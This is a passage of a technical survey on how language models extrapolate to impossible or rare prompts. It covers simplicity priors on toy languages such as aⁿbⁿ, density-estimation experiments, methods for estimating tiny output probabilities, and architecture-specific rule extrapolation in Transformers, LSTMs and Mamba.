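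Their example is the prompt bbaab, given to a model trained on aⁿbⁿ. The prompt has three b's and two a's, so the rule that the counts are equal requires one more a. The rule that no a follows a b forbids that, if it still applies. The training language consists of the strings that satisfy both rules, so a full explanation has to combine them and specify what happens when they conflict. Three ways of doing this make the same predictions until the first b appears, and then differ as follows.

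| What the explanation does after the first b | Completion of bbaab |
|---|---|
| Adds whichever letter is scarcer until the counts match, then stops | a |
| Never adds an a; adds b's until there are at least as many as a's, then stops | nothing |
| Adds b's until the latest run of b's is as long as the run of a's before it, then stops | b |

The three explanations make the same predictions on real training strings. After aab each adds a b, and after aabb each stops. If their shortest programs took 40, 42 and 43 bits, and we ignored all other explanations, their weights would be in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. The ideal predictor would then add an a with probability 73%, stop with 18% and add a b with 9%. These lengths are invented, since nobody can compute the true ones. Unlike the uncertainty in ordinary statistics, this uncertainty does not shrink with more training data.

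Mészáros and colleagues argue informally that completing a prompt from the simplest explanations is consistent with rule extrapolation. This is true if the explanations that keep the counts equal are the short ones. They also suggest that "a's before b's" is a simpler rule than "equal counts", but this doesn't help to rank the explanations in the table, because each contains some form of both rules. The ranking depends on how many extra bits it takes to specify one way of resolving the conflict rather than another.

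People don't agree on the natural answer either. In a pilot study with 14 participants, Mészáros and colleagues showed each person three strings from aⁿbⁿ and asked them to finish several others, including abaa. Of the valid completed strings, 41.5% had equal numbers of a's and b's. The researchers offer this result only as a rough comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that one completion is obviously the simplest.

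### Simplest on which machine?

Program length also depends on the machine. Suppose a second universal machine has a built-in instruction for measuring the latest run of a letter, which shortens the third program from 43 bits to 37 and leaves the others unchanged. With the same training data and prompt, the ideal predictor now adds a b with probability 86% and an a with probability 11%.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives a starker example. On a natural-looking machine, a string of all zeros is simpler than one that switches from zeros to ones, but on a stranger, equally universal machine, the reverse is true. The two machines can therefore lead to opposite predictions after a run of zeros.

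The usual defence is that changing the machine changes the bounds only by a constant, an invariance theorem summarised in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The constant is the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. This is a good defence on ordinary data. Suppose the wrong explanation starts with a 100-bit advantage but predicts each token one bit worse than the right one. After 100 tokens the two have equal weight, and from then on the right one has more. But if two explanations differ only on impossible prompts, the data never changes their relative weight, so any advantage the machine gives one of them is permanent.

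*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that for a short sequence and any continuation, some choice of machine predicts that continuation. It proposes putting prior knowledge before the sequence, in the extreme case all scientific knowledge, so that the whole is long and the choice of machine matters little. This has some force for web text, which contains miscounted lists and unbalanced brackets along with what people wrote after them, and so provides real evidence about how a text continues after breaking a rule. Few prompts a user could type are impossible in the way that bbaab is in aⁿbⁿ data. But correct aⁿbⁿ strings, however many there are, contain no evidence about what follows a broken rule, and the web must contain little for the strangest prompts.

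One could also average over all machines, as Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction does, but its results show that the priors this can produce form the same class as Solomonoff's. One still has to decide how much weight each machine gets.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a relative measure of simplicity, based on how short a description is for someone who already has certain information, such as a computer with its stored files and network connection. They give up on an absolute measure because any set of prior weights can be presented as a preference for short descriptions in some language, so "simple" on its own can mean almost anything. They prove that a predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the predictor's code contains additional information about the data. They also argue, on what they call preliminary evidence, that frontier AI systems roughly approximate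 Solomonoff induction.

If large models approximate Solomonoff induction, that would help to explain why they do well on so many kinds of new problem, but it would not determine how they complete bbaab. To predict the completion, one would also need to know which reference machine the network approximates. For a real network, the obvious candidates are its architecture and the way its optimiser searches for weights. Calling a network an approximate Solomonoff predictor therefore restates the question of how architecture and optimiser affect its behaviour on impossible prompts.

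### Do real networks prefer simple functions?

Some evidence suggests that they do, even before training. A unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows how this can happen. It multiplies the inputs by weights drawn from −1, 0 and 1, adds either 0.5 or −0.5, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 18 possible settings and 16 possible functions of two such inputs. Eight of the settings (44%) give a constant output, compared with two of the functions (12.5%), and no setting outputs 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Choosing the unit's settings at random is therefore very different from choosing a function at random.

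Researchers have reported similar preferences in larger networks, but with different measures of simplicity. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) found that random weights tend to produce functions whose list of outputs is easy to compress. According to Mészáros and colleagues, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) found a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity in language models, including ones with random weights. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so experiments have to use a stand-in for it. Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the length of a program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations are meant to match what a Transformer does easily, and used that length to explain which tasks Transformers can extend to longer inputs.

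These measures can disagree. In most programming languages, a very short program can check whether a string has an even number of a's by flipping a single bit at every a. But such checks are hard for Transformers, as Zhou and colleagues observed, and Mészáros and colleagues think this may be why their Transformer did badly on toy languages with a rule of this kind. A rule that is simple to program can be complicated for a particular architecture, much as a string's complexity can depend on the choice of reference machine.

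Mészáros and colleagues also followed single networks through training on aⁿbⁿ, recording the probability of every eight-letter string of a's and b's. Of the 256 strings, nine have all their a's before their b's, and only one of those, aaaabbbb, has equal counts and so belongs to the language. The Transformer at first spread its probability roughly evenly, then moved it towards the strings with a's before b's, and later towards aaaabbbb. A Mamba network gave the most probability to strings with a's before b's while its weights were still random. The paper shows only one run for each architecture, so the difference may be partly chance.

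The researchers take the Transformer's learning order as a sign of simplicity bias, because ordering the letters is an easier rule than counting them. This is plausible, but a more mundane explanation is that the network can learn that no a follows a b from the previous letter alone, which reduces the loss at once, whereas counting requires information from the whole string. In either case, the figures give the probabilities of complete strings and don't show what the network would generate after bbaab, a sequence it almost never produces itself by the end of training.

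A bias towards simple functions makes some behaviour less likely. A network probably won't follow a separate, elaborate rule for each impossible prompt, because those rules would take too much information to specify. But adding an a, stopping and adding a b are all simple. Predicting which one the network will do requires a measure of simplicity that is accurate to within a few bits and applies to the trained network, including any biases the optimiser has added, and none of the measures above comes close to this.

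### Turning the theory into tests

The three explanations of aⁿbⁿ are still useful for designing experiments. Given the prompt abaa, a model following any of them would add bb: under the first to even up the counts, under the second because there are fewer b's than a's, and under the third to match the last two a's. The prompt bbaab separates them, because the model would add an a under the first, stop under the second and add a b under the third. Mészáros and colleagues check the rule "a's before b's" on the completion alone, so all three responses pass it, and only the count of letters distinguishes the first explanation from the others.

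The ideal theory also implies that if two explanations fit every possible training string equally well, training on more strings from the same source should not change their relative weights. One way to test this is to keep training a small model on aⁿbⁿ after its loss has flattened and watch how it completes bbaab. If the completions keep changing, something other than the fit to the data is changing them, and the optimiser is an obvious candidate. If they stay the same but differ between a Transformer and an LSTM trained on the same strings, the architecture is helping to set the explanations' relative weights, which the theory attributes to the reference machine.

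Treating a prompt as evidence of its source suggests a different comparison for models trained on natural text. One can search the training corpus for random strings, such as those in corrupted files and quoted passwords, measure how often they are followed by more random text or a return to prose, and compare those rates with what the model writes after new random strings. A close match would suggest that the model had learned something about where such strings come from. If the model repeated the prompt in a loop but documents in the corpus rarely did so, it would be relying on some more general tendency.

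## How behaviour on rare sequences is measured, and what was found

Nobody knows how much probability a rare English sentence should have, so researchers can't show that a model gives it too little. Measuring how often a model does something strange is also difficult, because a behaviour that follows one prompt in a hundred million will most likely never appear in a test of a million prompts.

### A language with known probabilities

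The true probabilities of English sentences are unknown, so LeBrun and colleagues used a language model in place of English. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2, an early Transformer from OpenAI, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. The chain rule gives the exact probability of any string in this language. For example, "so what's going to happen?" has a log-probability of −17.4, and a sentence about fisheries in a global financial crisis has a log-probability of −41.5.

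They trained new GPT-2 networks and an LSTM on a million sentences sampled from this language, then scored 500,000 sentences that the networks had not seen. With p for the artificial language and q for the new network, the error on a sentence is

error(x) = log q(x) − log p(x).

In natural logarithms, an error of −2.3 means that the network gives the sentence a tenth of its true probability.

Most of the errors were negative, and they were larger for rarer sentences. Any imperfect model underestimates the log probability of sentences drawn from p on average, because its average error is minus the KL divergence, which can't be positive. The dependence on rarity is more informative. Rare sentences tend to be long, so small errors add up over more tokens, but the errors on long sentences were larger than their length times the average error per token.

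After about five passes through the data, the medium GPT-2 gave nearly the right probability to the sentences it had trained on, common or rare, but it still underestimated the probability of unseen sentences. When the networks received fresh sentences in every round, 30 million in all, the errors shrank and then levelled off over most of the range. The Transformers reduced them much more efficiently than the LSTM. Thirty million sentences is a tiny corpus by current standards, so this plateau is weak evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens.

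Probabilities sum to one, so a network that underestimates the probability of real sentences must overestimate that of other strings. The networks did not overestimate common sentences, so LeBrun and colleagues applied up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the resulting 15 million strings. The medium GPT-2's estimates were about right after some edits and too high after more. It also overestimated the probability of strings of random tokens.

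A large ratio can still involve very little probability. A network that gives 10⁻¹⁴⁰ to a string that should have 10⁻¹⁵⁰ overestimates its probability by a factor of ten billion, but this takes a negligible amount of probability from real sentences. Finding the total probability the network gives to malformed strings would require adding up the probabilities of all of them, or sampling from the network and counting how many samples are malformed. A low loss limits how much probability a network can give to impossible text, but that limit doesn't apply directly here, because a GPT-2 gives every string some probability and so no string in this language is strictly impossible.

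The "true" probability of a random string is only the probability the original GPT-2 assigns to it, and such strings are unlike anything that model was trained on. The experiment therefore compares two networks of the same architecture and size. The new network was trained on 30 million samples from the original, but still gave most random strings a higher probability than the original did. Those samples included almost nothing resembling random strings, so they contained little information about the probabilities the original assigns to them, and having the same architecture was not enough to reproduce those probabilities.

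The new network gave most random strings too high a probability whether or not LeBrun and colleagues adjusted the original network's probabilities before sampling from it. In the main experiments, they raised each token's probability to the power 1/0.85 and rescaled, which makes improbable tokens even less probable. They concede that a language generated by a network is probably less structured than a natural one.

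The loss may be partly responsible. It penalises a model without limit for giving too little probability to text that occurs, but only indirectly for giving too much to text that doesn't, so spreading some probability widely protects against large penalties while adding little to the loss. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) reused the artificial-language method with 10,000 training sequences, but trained a model on an approximation of total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all strings, and it counts both kinds of error equally. The resulting model overestimated the probability of edited strings less than an ordinarily trained one did, especially in the long tail.

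A model can overestimate the probability of malformed strings and still rate them less probable than well-formed ones. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) examined 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were unrelated, because it depends on what a sentence says as well as on its form. For example, a grammatical sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke can be less probable than a common phrase with a mistake in it. Across pairs whose sentences differed as little as possible in meaning, differences in model probability correlated with differences in human judgements.

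### Numbers written as words

In a more recent experiment, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026, *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*) built a simple language by writing out the numbers from zero to two million in English words and assigning each a probability by formula. They trained a GPT-2-like network with 6.3 million parameters on samples amounting to 10% of the language, so most numbers never occurred in training. The table gives their estimates of the KL divergence between the formula's distribution and the network's, early in training and at the end.

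| Distribution | What determines a number's probability | Early | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing; all are equal | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| Linear | Its size | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Wave repeating every 10 numbers | Its last digit | 0.43 | 0.007 |
| Wave repeating every 3 numbers | Its remainder on division by 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Binomial | Its distance from one million | 82 | 25 |

The network did very well on numbers it had never seen when the pattern was visible in the words. The last digit of "one hundred and twelve" or "one hundred and thirty two" can be read from the final word, so what the network learns about one number carries over to others. This result is much better than one would expect from the artificial-language experiments, though the language here is far simpler.

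The network failed to learn the wave that repeats every three numbers. Under the wave's formula, a number that leaves remainder 1 is about 14 times as probable as one that leaves remainder 2, but the network gave them roughly equal probabilities. As with the even-or-odd checks in toy languages, a rule that is easy to program was apparently hard for this network to learn. Ranga and colleagues tested only one architecture, so their result does not establish whether an LSTM would have learned the pattern more easily.

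The binomial divergence of 25 indicates a poor fit somewhere, but it is not a reliable number of nats. Ranga and colleagues estimated the divergence as half the average squared difference between the log-probabilities, which is accurate only when the two distributions are close. The network's probabilities followed the true ones well near one million, and they attribute the large value to numbers whose true probability is almost zero.

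A parser can check whether a number is well formed, so the network's malformed output could also be counted directly. This gives the total probability of malformed output, which ratios for individual strings do not. That probability quickly fell below 1% but stayed above zero, however long the network was trained. Training on more of the language for the same number of steps made little difference.

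When trained on the uniform distribution, the network also overrated certain short numbers. It should have given each number a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but it gave clearly more to "one" through "ten" and the multiples of ten, which appear most often inside longer numbers, and it overrated "one" the most. The network probably learned from the many longer numbers ending in "one", such as "two thousand and one", that a number often ends after that word. It then applied this at the start of a text, where "one" is nearly always followed by "hundred", "thousand" or "million".

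### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

The experiments above compare probabilities of given strings. To find out how often a model does something, one has to search over many inputs or outputs, and Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave this problem a precise form. They take a distribution D over inputs, a model M, and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output. Low-probability estimation is the task of finding

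Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D

when this is too small to measure by random sampling. If someone tries a million inputs and never sees the behaviour, its probability could just as well be 10⁻¹⁰ as 10⁻²⁰.

In the tests, the model always outputs its most probable next token, and the behaviour being measured is outputting one particular token. The inputs come from eight distributions, each of which draws tokens independently from a source such as English words, Spanish word fragments, Python code or hexadecimal digits. The resulting inputs, one of which contains the words "is invent School not found from", are also very low-probability sequences in the sense used here.

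Wu and Hilton ran small Transformers of one, two and four layers on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. From the results, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a distribution that makes the behaviour common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs some token only when two particular words appear in two particular positions, and each word appears in its position independently with probability 10⁻⁴. The behaviour then has a probability of 10⁻⁸. If we instead draw each word half the time, the behaviour appears in a quarter of the samples. We weight each of those samples by its original probability divided by its new one, which is (10⁻⁴ / 0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁸. Averaging over all the samples gives a quarter of that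 weight, or 10⁻⁸, which is the correct probability.

For a real network, nobody knows the two words in advance. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score and makes them more frequent, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The first, simpler method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

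Both methods have to find inputs that produce the behaviour, which can be impossible even when its probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of how likely the chosen one is.

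**Extrapolation from activations** is an attempt to use this kind of reasoning. Activations are the numbers inside a network as it processes an input, and the last set of them determines the scores of all possible next tokens. Wu and Hilton recorded this last set for n ordinary inputs and split each one into a component along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. They then combined every component with every remainder, which turns n real sets of activations into n² artificial ones, and counted how many of these would produce the target token. With n = 65,536 there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough in principle to detect a probability of 10⁻⁹.

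All the methods did better than naive sampling, and importance sampling did best. A simpler extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, barely improved on a constant guess.

### The 2026 criticism

How to score such estimates turned out to matter a great deal. For a true probability p and an estimate r, Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1.

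The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimate r to a × rᶜ + b, fitting the constants a, b and c to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this correction requires true probabilities, which are what the methods are supposed to estimate. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise an underestimate than an overestimate.

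Their other objection concerns the recombined activations. Wu and Hilton transform the activations before splitting them so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, let u be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let v be 1 when u is 0, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between u and v is zero, and they are never both 1. Yet shuffling their observed values separately and recombining them would give u = 1 and v = 1 in a ninth of the pairs. In the experiments, the method overestimated probabilities in a similar way, most severely for the rarest tokens.

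Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the rare event into a series of likelier ones. It requires a score for how close an input comes to producing the behaviour. We draw a thousand inputs, keep the hundred with the highest scores, copy them, and alter the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the lowest score among those hundred. We then keep the top tenth again and repeat. Each step has a probability of about 0.1, so ten steps reach a behaviour with a probability of about 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰. This takes roughly 10,000 evaluations, whereas direct sampling would need about a hundred billion to see the behaviour ten times.

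They apply this to activations, measuring closeness by how far the target token's score falls below the highest score among the other tokens. When the loss penalised over- and underestimates about equally, their method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates far more, the recombination method did better than theirs because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling was no longer the best method, probably because its estimates of zero were now scored without adjustment.

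The new method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations. By default, it still assumes that the activations' coordinates are independent, though it now does so explicitly. It can also sample activations that no text would produce. The reference values are uncertain too, because 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences of an output with probability 10⁻⁹, for a standard error of 48%. All of this evidence comes from Transformers with at most four layers, so it doesn't show which method would work best on a large model.

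### Rare completions of an ordinary prompt

The same techniques work when the prompt stays fixed and the rare event is an unusual completion. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied a model with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They gave it the beginning of a story about a rhinoceros and asked how often the next 100 tokens would be very hard to read, according to an index based on word and sentence length.

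Dorman and colleagues' sampler starts from one completion, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the result so that, over time, hard-to-read completions appear much more often than the model would normally produce them. Reweighting then recovers the original probabilities. With the same budget of about 400 million tokens, direct sampling hardly got beyond the range of the training stories, while the biased sampler went well past it, to densities orders of magnitude lower. They warn that estimates at such low densities could still change substantially with longer runs, though they expect the order of magnitude to be right.

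Many of the most extreme completions were highly repetitive. In one, a character's name turned into "Trurururu", with the syllable repeated dozens of times. No child's story contains anything like this, yet the model gave such completions high probability. Dorman and colleagues suggest that outside the range of its training data, the model falls back on basic patterns that favour repetition.

This is consistent with the general tendency to copy that models learn from ordinary text, where after twenty repeats of a syllable another repeat is likely. But the index scores long words as harder to read, and a syllable repeated over and over makes a very long word. Among hard-to-read completions, the sampler also tends to select those to which the model assigns the highest probability. The experiment therefore shows that this model can easily produce unreadable text by repetition, but not how it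 behaves on other kinds of strange text.

Researchers use similar methods to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a modified copy of the model that gives such answers more often, then reweight the samples to correct for the modification. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. Models often produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts even when their single most likely answer was harmless. Harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for similarly worded prompts.

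In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not from a modified copy. They repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers whose internal representations suggest the rare event is near. On safety-related tasks, this method was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling for both small and large models.

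### Choosing the inputs

The probability of misbehaviour over many prompts depends on which prompts are drawn, and Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show by how much in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate 40-token prompts by drawing random points in the embedding space of a small auxiliary model and replacing each point with the nearest token. They use splitting, in steps of 0.1, to estimate how often a model responds with a runaway answer of at least 20,000 tokens or with extreme repetition.

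With Qwen3-0.6B as the auxiliary model, the probability of a runaway answer ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran on after all 200 test prompts. For two commercial models, each at a high reasoning setting, the probability was about 0.013 (GPT-5.4) and 0.0003 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no text. Claude's figure also reflects the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

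Large models evidently respond very differently to the same strange strings. The comparison can't show why, because the models differ in architecture, training data and later training.

Changing only the auxiliary model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced runaway answers to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own token representations, and to 0.93% of those built from Qwen's. Both figures can be correct because they describe different sets of prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of behaviour in ordinary use. The method agreed well with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but these covered only probabilities high enough for direct sampling to measure.

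For a toy grammar, one can list every impossible string of eight letters and give each the same weight. With a realistic vocabulary, there is no such obvious choice of inputs. For safety testing, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input that a deployed model might receive, but someone still has to decide how much weight each kind of input gets. For example, drawing 40 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a total probability of only about 10⁻¹⁸³ to all prompts that consist of one token repeated 40 times. A model could fail on every one of those prompts, which anyone can type in a few seconds, and its estimated failure rate would still be practically zero.

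## How architecture shapes the continuation of impossible prompts

In a toy language, researchers can give the same impossible prompts to networks of different architectures and compare their outputs. A related test uses so few training examples that several simple rules fit them. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained each network on a single example, with a row of a's as input and a row of b's of the same length as output. They then tested it on inputs up to ten letters shorter or longer. If the example paired 40 a's with 40 b's, counting and memorising would both fit it perfectly, but given 43 a's, a network that had learned to count would produce 43 b's and one that had memorised the example would produce 40.

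Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained 100 networks of each kind, varying only the random seed. After training on an example of 40 letters, every plain LSTM counted correctly on all the test inputs. The share that did so fell to 97% with 30 letters, 7% with 20 and zero with 10. However long the example was, more than 97% of the Transformers gave the memorised answer every time, as did more than 90% of the convolutional networks, which combine each token with its near neighbours.

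When the output was twice as long as the input, the rule the LSTMs learned depended on the length of the example. After training on 10 a's and 20 b's, 95% of the plain LSTMs learned to add ten, so they answered 11 a's with 21 b's. After training on 20 a's and 40 b's, 94% learned to double, so they answered 21 a's with 42 b's. The Transformers again memorised the training example.

Transformers don't always memorise, however. In another task, each input had four identical letters on either side of a middle letter, as in aaaabaaaa, and the output was the middle letter, which was also the fifth from the left. When the number of surrounding letters changed, 69% of Transformers always gave the middle letter, compared with 5% of plain LSTMs, while every convolutional network gave the fifth.

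The preferred rule changed in only three of 136 variations of the networks' settings. The strength of a preference could still depend heavily on dropout, which switches off random units during training. With little dropout, networks moved away from the middle-letter rule.

### What each architecture carries forward

An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a set of memory cells. Each cell keeps a fraction f of its old value and adds something to it:

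new value = f × old value + amount added.

If f stays at 1 and the cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, it holds the difference between the two counts. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) shows that LSTMs can count without limit and learn to do so, whereas GRUs, which have a similar design, cannot. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) points out that one counter is enough to recognise aⁿbⁿ or correctly matched brackets of a single kind. Such a counter may be why so many LSTMs learned to count from one long example.

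A Transformer has no running memory of this kind. At each position, its attention mechanism scores the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average information from those tokens. The average over 40 a's is the same as the average over 10, so it doesn't by itself show how many there are, but it does show proportions. After bbaab, a's make up two fifths of the letters, and one more a brings their share to half. A Transformer can therefore check that two counts are equal without computing either. Attention can also pick out one earlier token by its content, for instance by finding the last occurrence of the current word and reading what followed it.

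Like an LSTM, Mamba updates its state by multiplying the old state by a factor f and adding new information. In Mamba, f and the amount added depend only on the current input, whereas in an LSTM they also depend on what the network has already stored. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove that networks like Mamba can count. These networks can also recall the latest value written to memory over inputs of any length, which Transformers do unreliably in practice. But Sarrof and colleagues also prove that no Mamba model with limited numerical precision can compute parity (whether a count is odd or even) for inputs of every length.

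A cell could track parity by starting at 1 and flipping its sign at every a, which requires f = −1. Mamba can't do this because its f is never negative. Over a long run of a's, its activations settle towards fixed values instead of alternating. An LSTM avoids the problem because the effect of an a can depend on the current contents of its memory.

Transformers can represent parity in principle, but changing any one bit reverses the answer, and training seldom produces the very precisely tuned weights required. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small Transformers on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings. Only 256 such strings exist, yet accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%, not much better than guessing.

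Mamba's limitation is specific to its early versions. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, let the update rotate values in a plane, where a half-turn has the same effect as multiplying by −1. Their network almost perfectly solved arithmetic tasks on which Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes other recurrent layers that gain this ability from negative values and track changing information better than Transformers. These layers are worse at recalling earlier text because their memory has a fixed size, which is a reason to combine them with attention.

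### Rule extrapolation in six languages

Mészáros and colleagues compared how different architectures continue impossible prompts. They used six toy languages, each defined by two rules, and checked whether the finished string still obeyed one rule after the prompt had broken the other. They trained Transformers, LSTMs, Mamba networks, simple linear models and xLSTMs, a recent extension of the LSTM with a matrix-valued memory. Training strings had up to 256 letters, and each result is an average over five seeds. The networks always output their most probable next token.

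The table shows how often the remaining rule survived. Chance is the score of a model that gives every token the same probability.

| Language | Remaining rule | Transformer | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any string with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 45% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 50% |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | Even number of a's | 7% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
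| aⁿbⁿ | Equal counts | 66% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 15% |
| Round and square brackets, nested | Square brackets match and nest | 98% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 13% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Equal counts | 19% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Round and square brackets, free to cross | Square brackets match | 98% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 13% |

The table omits the linear model because it never learned the languages, but its score on aⁿbⁿ is a useful baseline. It stopped immediately after every prompt and scored 27.5% because some prompts already had equal numbers of a's and b's. Mamba's 30% is barely higher, so it may hardly ever have added the letters needed to make the counts equal.

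An LSTM can count, and on aⁿbⁿ the other four architectures all kept the counts equal after ordinary prompts. So being able to count doesn't guarantee that a network will keep counting once the letters are out of order. The Transformer's advantage may come from the way attention averages. A uniform average gives the same result for aaabb and babaa because both contain the same share of a's. An LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ is never trained on an a that follows a b, so nothing in training makes its counter respond to that a in the usual way. Mészáros and colleagues did not test this explanation.

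The bracket languages suggest something similar. Each impossible prompt began with a stray closing parenthesis, which no later token could repair, and then opened a square bracket. The LSTM closed square brackets correctly every time when brackets could cross, as in ([)], but only 54% of the time when they had to nest. With crossing brackets, a network can keep a separate count for each kind, so the stray parenthesis does not affect the count of square brackets. With nested brackets, it must track which kind opened last, and a stray parenthesis could disrupt that record.

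The ranking reverses on the languages with an even number of a's, which fits the Transformer's difficulty with parity. Mamba provably can't compute parity for strings of every length, but these strings were short enough for an approximate method to work, so its 96% on bⁿa²ᵐ is consistent with the proof.

Mészáros and colleagues also followed a single LSTM and a single Mamba network as they learned aⁿbⁿ. Like the Transformer described earlier, the LSTM learned to put the a's before the b's and then to match their numbers, but with a shorter gap between the two. Mamba assigned most of its probability to strings that follow both rules after about 3,000 passes through the data. The order of learning doesn't obviously explain the completions, since the Transformer and the LSTM learned the rules in the same order but continued impossible prompts differently.

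### How much of the difference is due to architecture

The most striking figure in the table, the Transformer's 7% on bⁿa²ᵐ, is weak evidence about impossible prompts because the Transformer hadn't learned the rule it would need to carry over to them. After ordinary prompts in the same language, it produced an even number of a's only 16% of the time, compared with 100% for the LSTM. On the other language with an even number of a's, the Transformer scored 39% after ordinary prompts and the LSTM 93%. The Transformer's standard deviation there was 40 points, which suggests that some seeds learned the rule well and others hardly at all.

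The comparison on aⁿbⁿ is fairer because all four architectures had learned to keep the counts equal, although only five ordinary prompts were available to test this. We can also calculate how close each came to the minimum loss. The training set was all 128 strings of the language with up to 256 letters. If they are equally likely, the lowest possible loss is ln 128, or 4.85 nats, per string. The reported loss is averaged over all positions, including the padding after short strings, so with 257 positions the minimum is about 0.0189 per position. The LSTM, the xLSTM and Mamba all reached 0.019, while the Transformer reached 0.022, roughly 0.8 nats per string above the minimum. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.0173, the three recurrent networks reached 0.017 and the Transformer 0.024.

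The architecture that followed the counting rule best was also the only one of the four that hadn't fully learned the training distribution. Its higher loss may be unrelated to its completions, but it means the comparison is not between equally good solutions. The three recurrent networks, which did fully learn the distribution, scored between 30% and 44%, with standard deviations across seeds of 4 to 25 points.

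For each rule, the researchers reported the highest accuracy a network reached, because small variations in the loss can accompany large changes in behaviour. This favours networks whose behaviour fluctuates. One that moved between 20% and 80% would score 80%, ahead of one that stayed at 50%. Reizinger and colleagues' ordinarily trained Transformer, described earlier, kept the counting rule on 43.7% of similar prompts, averaged over 20 seeds. That is 22 points below the Transformer's score here and almost exactly equal to the xLSTM's. Judging by the spread across the five seeds, the Transformer's lead on aⁿbⁿ is about 1.6 standard errors over the xLSTM, 2.4 over the LSTM and nearly 5 over Mamba.

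The ranking also depended on how the networks picked their tokens. When they sampled tokens according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, the LSTM ranked first overall. Suppose a completion needs four correct tokens and a network gives each a probability of 55%. The network will always succeed if it takes the most likely token, but only 9% of the time if it samples. Scoring networks on their most likely tokens can therefore make a slight preference look like a firmly learned rule.

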